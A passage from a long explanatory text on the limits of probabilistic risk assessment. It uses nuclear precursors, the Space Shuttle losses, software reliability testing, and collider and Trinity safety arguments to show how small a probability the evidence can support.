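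Different equipment can still fail from a shared cause. At the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin in 1975, two emergency pumps ran on electricity and a third on steam, so a power cut could not stop all of them. But all three took water from the same tank. Resin beads had leaked into the tank from the purification system and clogged every pump's strainers. At Salem 1 in New Jersey in 1983, both breakers that should have shut the reactor down automatically stuck in the same way, twice within days. An operator shut the reactor down by hand.

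β is hard to choose because multiple failures are rare, so there are few records of them for any particular kind of equipment. Analysts often borrow a value from other plants. In the example, using β = 0.1 instead of β = 0.01 changes the answer almost tenfold. Testing each generator by itself for much longer would provide no information about β.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Every number in the tree is an estimate, so analysts replace each one with a range of possible values. They often use a *lognormal* distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and describe its width by the ratio of its 95th percentile to its median. A computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the accident frequency, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in the accident frequency.

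Multiplying uncertain quantities widens the range. If the estimate for a path is the product of three quantities with independent errors, each uncertain by a factor of 10 in this sense, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10^√3, or about 54.

The errors are often not independent. An engineer who has underestimated the failure rate of one generator has also underestimated it for an identical one. Suppose the true failure probability is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0019. The average is 0.001, but the average chance that both fail (leaving shared causes aside) is

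(0.0001² + 0.0019²) ÷ 2 = 1.8 in a million,

almost twice the figure that comes from squaring the average. With a wider range, the gap grows. A computer that draws a separate value for each generator will miss this effect.

The final range also covers only the accidents in the model. If nobody has included the accident sequence with the clogged strainers, running the calculation for longer will not add it.

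### Learning from near misses

Real events can reveal some of those missing paths long before an accident does. A *precursor* is an event that completed part of the path to a severe accident without reaching it. An NRC programme quantifies how close each precursor came to a severe accident.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses grid power and one of its two backup generators fails to start, but the other starts and engineers soon restore power, so no harm occurs. Analysts then set the probability of the two failures that occurred to 1 in their model of the plant, leave everything else at its normal probability, and recalculate. The result is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that such an event would have led to core damage.

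If the generators fail independently, the probability of an accident is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. If a tenth of generator failures share a cause (β = 0.1), and nobody yet knows why this one failed, the other had about a one-in-ten chance of failing with it, and the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The NRC calls a precursor "significant" at 0.001 or above, so whether this event would appear in the agency's reports to Congress depends only on β.

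Equipment can also be out of order without an initiating event. The analysts then calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while the fault lasted. A generator that was broken for a month would add about 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 ÷ 12, or 8 in 10 million, if failures are independent. That is just below one in a million, the level at which the NRC counts a fault as a precursor. The analysts also look for overlapping faults, because a month without one generator is much more dangerous if the other was dismantled for maintenance for five of those days. They can miss some overlaps because plants usually do not have to report the failure of one part of a system that has spares.

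According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), American plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and a first screening removed 141 of them. The agency identified ten precursors for the year, including one from an inspection without an event report. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme. But two of those 74, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, so the number of precursors is a poor guide to the level of risk.

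The most serious ones are older. NRC's list of significant precursors has only four entries after 1990, the last from 2002. These are some of the events on it:

| Date | Plant | What happened | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | Browns Ferry 1, Alabama | An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables, and the reactor lost all its emergency core cooling | 0.4 |
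| November 1975 | Kewaunee, Wisconsin | Resin beads clogged the strainers of three pumps | 0.03 |
| September 1977 | Davis-Besse, Ohio | A relief valve opened and closed repeatedly, then stuck open | 0.001 |
| March 1978 | Rancho Seco, California | Instruments lost power and misled the operators, and a steam generator boiled dry | 0.3 |
| February 2002 | Davis-Besse, Ohio | Inspectors found damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, along with faults in the emergency cooling | 0.006 |

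The 1977 event at Davis-Besse is the most instructive because it most resembled the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania eighteen months later. The same kind of valve stuck open there, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the core melted. At Davis-Besse the reactor had been running at low power, and the operators had noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. The event therefore scored one in a thousand, which is the bottom of NRC's range for significant precursors and three hundred times below the dried-out steam generator. That score may have been fair for that day at that plant, but it did not include the chance that other operators, at full power, would misunderstand the same fault.

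### Asking experts and checking their answers

For some inputs, such as how often an earthquake larger than any on record would strike a site, analysts have neither failure records nor precursors, so they have to ask specialists. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised a way to test specialists before relying on them. He called it the *classical model* and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991).

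Each expert answers the questions of interest and about ten *calibration questions* from the same field. The analysts know the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. If the expert judges uncertainty well, over many questions 5 per cent of the true values will fall below the range, 45 per cent between the bottom of the range and the median, 45 per cent between the median and the top of the range, and 5 per cent above the range.

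Cooke's *calibration score* is the probability that a perfect judge of uncertainty would, by chance, depart from those percentages at least as far as this expert did. If all ten true values fall inside an expert's ranges, five on each side of the median, the score is about 0.55. If only four of the ten fall inside, with three below and three above, the score is about 0.002. An expert could score well by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are. The product is the expert's weight, except that experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The final answer is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

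A confident expert with a poor record therefore has almost no influence, even though colleagues might have deferred to them in a meeting. The procedure is uncomfortable for the experts, but it identifies those who give ranges that are too narrow, as most specialists who have taken such tests did.

Researchers validate the method by deriving the weights from some of the calibration questions and checking how well the weighted group predicts the answers to the rest. Robert Clemen, an American decision analyst, tested 14 studies this way in 2008 and found that Cooke's weights outperformed a simple average of the experts in only nine, which could easily be chance. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke applied a more thorough version of the test to 33 newer studies, and the weights outperformed the average in 26. On balance the evidence favours weighting, though the stronger result comes partly from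 Cooke, who invented the method.

The calibration questions are the weak point when experts assess very rare accidents. The questions need known answers, so they concern things that people have measured. They can show that an expert predicts next year's pump failures within a sensible range, but they cannot show whether the same expert can judge an event that occurs once in a million years.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

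In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full PRA of a nuclear power station, prepared by a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study examined two American reactors and estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. According to its summary for the public, a hundred reactors were about as likely to kill a thousand people as meteorites were.

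NRC then appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that their uncertainty ranges were much too narrow. It blamed sparse data, doubtful statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. It also found the study's summary misleading. But the group liked the method and, as NRC noted in its 1981 handbook on fault trees, wanted engineers to use it more widely. The group's call for analysis of precursors led to NRC's programme.

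In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. A pump failure shut the reactor down, and a relief valve opened and stuck. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

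Both supporters and critics of the Reactor Safety Study could cite the Three Mile Island accident as evidence. The study had concluded that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, on which regulators had concentrated, and Three Mile Island was a small leak that human error made worse. But Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, point out that the core melted mainly because the control room lacked the instruments to show what was wrong. The Reactor Safety Study had left this out of its estimate of how often a reactor would go without emergency cooling water.

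### How many core melts to count

The later accident record is a direct check on the figure of 1 in 20,000, but the result depends on what one counts. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents (Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011) in about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, though other ways of counting are equally defensible.

| What counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate |
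|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents anywhere | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Melted cores anywhere, since three melted at Fukushima | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Accidents up to Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | about 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents from causes that analysts already recognised | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

The observed rate is four to ten times the calculated rate in every row except the last. Chance could explain some of the gap. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the probability of three or more such accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would still be about 4 per cent. It is also somewhat unfair to judge a study of two American reactors by Chernobyl, whose Soviet design had quite different faults, or by plants on a coast exposed to tsunamis.

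The last row comes from Benjamin and colleagues, who treat only Fukushima as a known risk and find that the resulting rate is close to the study's. They admit that some people would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk too. A larger problem is that excluding unforeseen accidents tests only how well the analysts calculated the risks they foresaw. People who live near a reactor are exposed to accidents from every cause, including those missing from the model.

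Precursors give another estimate, which does not require any core to have melted. A 1982 study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory for NRC combined the conditional probabilities of the precursors from 1969 to 1979. It estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 34 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. The nuclear industry objected that this was far too high because the analysts had given operators too little credit for correcting problems. NRC's present figures for two events, the candle fire and the dried-out steam generator, add up to 0.7 of an accident, so such an estimate depends heavily on judgements about what a few people would have done next.

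### The Space Shuttle

NASA went without such calculations for much longer. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that it discouraged the agency from further quantitative risk analysis until after 1986. Engineers relied on failure mode and effects analysis and other methods that don't use probabilities. "Statistics don't count for anything," a former head of reliability at NASA said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

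The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

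The programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, which fits the engineers' estimate well. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. Their figure did not come from a PRA. A 1985 NASA safety document had stated that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", which treats an aim as a measurement.

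NASA's later use of PRA is a fairer test of the method. According to GAO's *Space Shuttle*, the National Research Council told NASA after the accident that it relied too much on qualitative assessments and should make more use of PRA. Limited analyses in the 1990s put the risk at 1 in 131 and then, in 1998, at 1 in 234. By late 1997 NASA had stopped using Freon to apply the external tank's insulating foam, to comply with a government directive. More foam then came off during launch and hit the spacecraft, which raised the total risk by about 80 per cent, according to a later reconstruction cited by Benjamin and colleagues. In 2003 a piece of foam from the tank made a hole in Columbia's wing, and the spacecraft broke up on its return to Earth.

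*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) made that reconstruction by adjusting NASA's final risk model to the Shuttle's design at earlier dates. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. It then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents had revealed them. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives the risk, taken from a newspaper report, as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next sixteen and 1 in 90 by the end. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce a slightly lower figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight.

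These figures are also calculated, with the benefit of hindsight. If the risk of losing the shuttle was 1 in 9 per flight and later 1 in 10, the chance that all 24 flights before Challenger would return safely was only about 7 per cent. So either NASA was lucky for five years or the reconstruction overestimates the risk of the early flights.

Benjamin and colleagues used the same model to estimate how much risk a good PRA would have missed. They reset the risks from foam and from the booster rockets to their low modern values, as if neither accident had happened. By this estimate, the true risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed PRA would have given at the time, and some 60 flights later it was still three times the PRA figure. The method assumes that analysts in the 1980s would have rated those two risks as low as they became after the Shuttle was repaired, and nobody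 can know whether they would have.

Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, attribute much of the optimism to leaving out human causes. They reviewed 54 failures and other serious incidents, mostly of rockets and spacecraft, and found that human error caused far more of them than faulty components did. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had entered a zero instead of a one in the exponent of a constant in the flight software. The staff who checked the software didn't understand it well enough to notice the error, and they tested it with default values instead of the flight values. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, but they have no comparable record for a sequence of mistakes like this one.

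### Finding weak points

Defenders of PRA often concede that its absolute numbers are unreliable but say that it is mainly useful for finding and ranking weak points. The example of the two generators shows why this is plausible. With β at a tenth, shared causes contribute over a hundred times as much as independent failures. If each generator were three times as likely to fail as the analysts thought, the estimated accident frequency would be too low by a factor of three. Shared causes would still dominate by about 40 to 1, so the advice to the designer would be the same. An error that affects two designs equally also tends to cancel out when an engineer compares them.

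Experience partly supports the claim. The Reactor Safety Study drew attention to small leaks four years before Three Mile Island. Hamlin calls a comprehensive PRA an effective tool for quantifying the main sources of risk, provided that everybody concerned supports it. Boyer, also at NASA, expected the Shuttle model to help managers spot new sources of risk as they emerged. But a ranking can include only the accidents in the model. According to a reconstruction by Benjamin and colleagues, the risks that went on to destroy two Shuttles were the ones that stood out least before the Challenger accident, so in that case a PRA would have got the ranking wrong as well as the total risk.

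A ranking is enough to decide what to repair first, but an acceptance criterion requires an absolute number. Benjamin and colleagues therefore propose adding a margin for risks that the analysts do not know about or have underrated, and they estimate its size from historical failure rates. The Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, built in a great hurry, initially failed about ten times as often as the known risks could explain. For the American Atlas rocket, the ratio was about three. For Delta, it was close to one, because its designers had started from the older Thor rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

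The world's rocket programmes could supply these ratios because they had 390 failures in 4,378 launches between 1957 and 1999. The hidden risks fell by half about every 40 flights, as engineers learned from each failure what to fix. Delta began with few hidden risks only because Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches. Engineers working on a system that must not have even one accident would have to choose the margin without such a record, and they could not count on failures to reduce the margin.

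## How small a probability the evidence can support

A calculated probability leaves out any cause that nobody has thought of. A record of actual use covers every cause, known or unknown, but it would have to be impossibly long to show on its own that a system is safe enough when the required probability is very small.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

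(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The limit for large LPG tanks follows from this rule, since 3 ÷ 3.4 million vessel-years is about 900 per billion vessel-years.

The rule of three gives an upper limit, which may be far above the true rate. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver damage, the company can claim only that the risk is probably below 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, warns that the rule can make a side effect that nobody has seen look more common than it is.

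For an aircraft system that may fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion flight hours, n has to be 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years for one unit. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example, which flies 3 million hours a year, would need 1,000 years. If nothing failed in the fleet's 25-year life, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, forty times the target. A single failure would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. The system must also stay the same throughout, so strictly speaking the count of hours restarts with every software update.

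### Testing, repairing and duplicating

In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli looked for a way around this. They considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That averages one failure every 10 billion hours, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour.

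| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

Programmers normally repair each fault they find, and a *reliability growth model* extrapolates from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter, on average. At that pace, the programmers would reach the target after removing 23 faults, but the remaining faults would rarely cause failures, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the optimistic assumption that the trend continued.

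Systems that act rarely are easier to test. If a computer has to respond to only one input a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 months. That could help with an emergency shutdown system, but not with a flight control computer, which handles ten or more inputs per second.

Another proposal was to have several teams write the same program separately and to combine the versions' outputs by majority vote. If the versions failed independently, a few mediocre programs would make one excellent system. Butler and Finelli replied that confirming independence would take the same impossible amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also give a reason to doubt independence. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so an input that causes one team's program to fail is more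 likely to cause another's to fail. This common-cause failure can occur even if the teams share no manual or mistaken idea.

### What a failure-free period predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out how much a clean record says about the future. Their method is Bayesian, which means that an observer starts with beliefs about the failure rate and revises them in the light of the record. Suppose the observer begins with no idea of the rate and treats all values as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, high rates have become less plausible, and the chance of surviving another t hours is

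t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a billion. On this reasoning, even if the Nimrod had flown for 30 years without failing, it would have had only a 50% chance of lasting 30 more.

An observer who strongly believes that the system is reliable before the test will still believe it afterward, but the test contributes little to that belief. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably last a million hours, one essentially has to believe it beforehand. A good record with earlier products gives such a belief only limited support. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, a similar calculation gives it a 1-in-12 chance of failing next time.

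Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers can build a reliable system but cannot know they have done so until it has been in use for a very long time. They mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime per year for a long time.

Inspecting the software can give some confidence. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out that a program with no faults will never fail, however long it runs. If the inspectors are 99 per cent sure that a program has no faults, it has at least a 99 per cent chance of running without failure for the whole life of every aircraft that carries it. To cover the other 1 per cent, regulators can rely on flight tests for the first six months with a small fleet, then on the experience of those six months for the next six with a larger fleet. Rushby and his co-authors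 think this is roughly how aviation already works, though they had yet to test whether the 99 per cent was realistic. The gradual approach also depends on the early accidents being bearable, so it offers no protection if the first failure could do unlimited damage.

### Starting from the least favourable belief

The assumption that all rates are equally likely is arbitrary, and an assessor who wants a system approved could choose a more favourable one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* removes some of this freedom. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, then calculates the worst result consistent with them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts with an expert who makes a single claim with a stated degree of confidence. Suppose the expert is 99 per cent sure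 that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. In the worst case, there is a 1 per cent chance that the system always fails, so the overall probability of failure on a demand is just over one in a hundred, almost all of it due to the expert's doubt.

Test results can reduce that figure, but slowly. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many failure-free demands would justify 99 per cent confidence that the next 46 will also be failure-free. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602. If the assessor states those beliefs only partially, the worst case requires between 39,000 and 47,000. For some sets of beliefs, no number of successes after a single failure is enough.

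Evidence from another setting can raise confidence only up to a point. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a driverless vehicle moving to new surroundings, where it has safely completed 200 test scenarios. Adding 1,000 safe scenarios from the old surroundings raises the conservative confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off. The record also has to be detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that brakes when it detects danger. If its log counts failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to be cautious.

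Testing can still support modest claims. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure support an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the probability of failure per demand. That was the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s allowed engineers to assume for safety-critical software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Requirements have become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. For a later British reactor design, the figure was one in a billion, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2011) in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*.

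In that review, they deny having set any fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate. Fast computers can now simulate far more hours of operation than engineers could once test. But the simulator might misrepresent the world, or the program that checks the results might be faulty. After billions of simulated hours, the possibility of such errors matters more than the number of hours.

### When the argument itself is wrong

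The same difficulty affects any very small probability that rests on reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express it with a standard formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's own argument is sound.

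Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe will happen. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report had put the probability at 10 per cent, the same doubts would hardly have changed it. Littlewood and Strigini had suggested a harsher version in 1993, which was to assume that the system fails whenever an assumption behind the calculation is false. Here that would give one in a thousand.

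A flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than the estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by no more than one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more.

To estimate how often scientific arguments fail, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had withdrawn about 6 papers in every 100,000. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues also consider calculation errors. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them, and about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

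These rates are only a rough guide to P(not A). Most of the errors in the journals were in rounding or copying and may not have changed any conclusions, while many papers with serious flaws are never retracted. Physicists may also be more careful than the average author, particularly when assessing a risk that could end the world. Even so, a value of P(not A) anywhere near one in a billion would be hard to defend.

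Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation from errors in the model (a simplified picture of the case in hand) and errors in the theory behind the model. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a spacecraft at Mars in 1999, when one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its theory. He worked from the flow of heat out of the planet before anyone knew that radioactivity supplied more, so rechecking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

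### The atmosphere and the Trinity test

In 1942 physicists planning the American atomic bomb asked whether its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and start a reaction that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the air lost it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*. The first bomb test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

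Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasoning in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the test. They made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the heated air would radiate energy faster than fusion could replace it. But they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

They gave no probability. The figure of "three in a million" comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, the director of the wartime laboratory in Chicago. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less.

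There are good reasons to doubt this account. Compton's own memoir, published three years earlier, describes the same worry but gives no such number. In 1976 Bethe denied that a small chance had remained and said that ignition was impossible. The calculation could not easily have produced a probability either, because it compares energy gained with energy lost to determine whether the fire spreads. If Compton did say "three in a million", he was probably judging how much doubt he would tolerate, or how likely the physicists were to be wrong.

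In 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman and contaminated inhabited islands. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out reactions in one form of lithium that supplied much of the energy. Their mistake was about yield, whereas the 1946 calculation was about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and that calculation had some margin for error. But Castle Bravo shows that an expert team working on a dangerous experiment could overlook an important reaction.

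### Particle colliders

Physicists faced a similar question about particle colliders. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a speck of "strange matter" that converted everything it touched into more of the same. Another fear was that space might drop into a lower energy state, destroying everything in a bubble that grew at the speed of light.

The main reassurance comes from cosmic rays, particles from space that have hit the Moon, the stars and the Earth's atmosphere for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions were dangerous, they should have destroyed the Moon by now. The comparison isn't exact, because debris from a cosmic ray collision moves fast and might fly straight through the Moon, whereas debris from a head-on collision in a machine could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. A 1999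 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State therefore considered strange matter formed in open space, which would slow down and eventually be drawn into new stars and destroy them. The analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, based on the number of exploding stars that astronomers see.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in the argument would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

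Physicists published no probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. In a 2008 paper that became central to the safety case, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano concluded that there was no risk of any significance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. By Ord's formula, the total probability of disaster could be that low only if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument, multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, were also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no human argument is that reliable.

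### What survivors can see

The RHIC had been running for about five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument that colliders were safe. That argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions. But even if such collisions destroyed almost every planet, the few remaining observers would all live on surviving planets and find no record of such a disaster on their own. Because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, this *observation selection effect* can undermine any argument of the form "it has never happened to us".

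One answer is that survival is still evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed the alternative, but would be right to suspect that they had missed on purpose. Suppose, similarly, that collisions are equally likely to be harmless or to have had a 99 per cent chance of destroying the Earth by now. Survival was certain in the first case and had a 1 per cent chance in the second, so the probability that collisions are harmless rises from 50 per cent to

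0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 99 per cent.

Someone who thinks the selection effect cancels the evidence keeps their estimate at 50 per cent. But the prisoner is one particular person who might have died, whereas if there are many planets, some observers would survive even in a deadly universe. Philosophers disagree about whether people on Earth should reason like the prisoner or like whichever observers happened to survive.

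Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the dispute by using evidence that does not depend on the Earth's survival alone. If planets were constantly being destroyed, most observers would live early in the history of the universe. The Earth formed rather late compared with similar planets, which would be surprising if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. The evidence about black holes is simpler, because an observer can check whether a distant star has survived without depending on that star to stay alive. The LHC's safe operation since 2009 is disputed evidence, since nobody would have survived to observe a disaster.

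### Guesses and independent arguments

The weakest number in Ord's formula is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues assumed a loss of at least 6.5 billion lives and supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. The risk would then have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume a chance that low without further argument, and said that the safety report should not be the final word.

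A critic can answer that 0.15 per cent is not an especially bold figure. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous, and a disaster would still require several speculative ideas in physics to all be true. The one known gap in the collider argument supports the critic a little, because the limit was lower after the correction. But one case is weak evidence, and the critic's figure is also a guess.

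Sometimes the guess can be replaced with a calculation. For the reactor with two backup generators, the core damage frequency was one in 100 million per year without shared causes and one in a million with them. An analyst who sees a one-in-ten chance that the generators do share causes of failure gets

0.9 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷,

eleven times the original figure. This works only for flaws that somebody can name.

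Others object that the formula would forbid everything, since no argument can exclude the possibility that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their own paper may be mistaken. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that a reader should take the one-in-a-billion report at face value, the estimate would still be about one in 10 million.

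Another argument that does not depend on the first can reduce the second term. Giddings and Mangano offered three arguments in sequence about tiny black holes at the LHC. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, so the Earth's survival shows that they are harmless. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or black holes like it would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail before the LHC could be dangerous in this way.

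The gain depends on how independent the arguments are. Two arguments that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed would both be flawed one time in a million if their flaws were unrelated. If the chance of disaster were one in a thousand when both were flawed, the second term would fall from one in a million to one in a billion. But if a tenth of the flaws affected both arguments, as with the generators, both would fail about one time in 10,000, and the second term would fall only to one in 10 million. Physicists who read the same papers and use the same astronomical data may share more than a tenth of their mistakes. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment.

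## Losses too large for the scale

Multiplying likelihood by severity works for the chlorine tank because a burst can harm only a limited number of people. Other hazards could harm everyone alive. For those hazards, the product can depend mostly on the rarest outcomes, for which the evidence is weakest.

Those outcomes matter more when probability falls slowly as losses grow. If accidents that kill ten times as many people are a hundred times rarer, each tenfold step in size adds a tenth as much to the expected deaths as the step before, and an assessor can soon ignore larger accidents. If they are ten times rarer, every step adds the same amount. If they are only five times rarer, each step adds twice as much as the last, and the largest possible accidents account for most of the expected deaths. All three patterns are *heavy-tailed* (or fat-tailed), meaning that the probability of a loss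 falls more slowly than exponentially as its size increases.

### Two thousand years of wars

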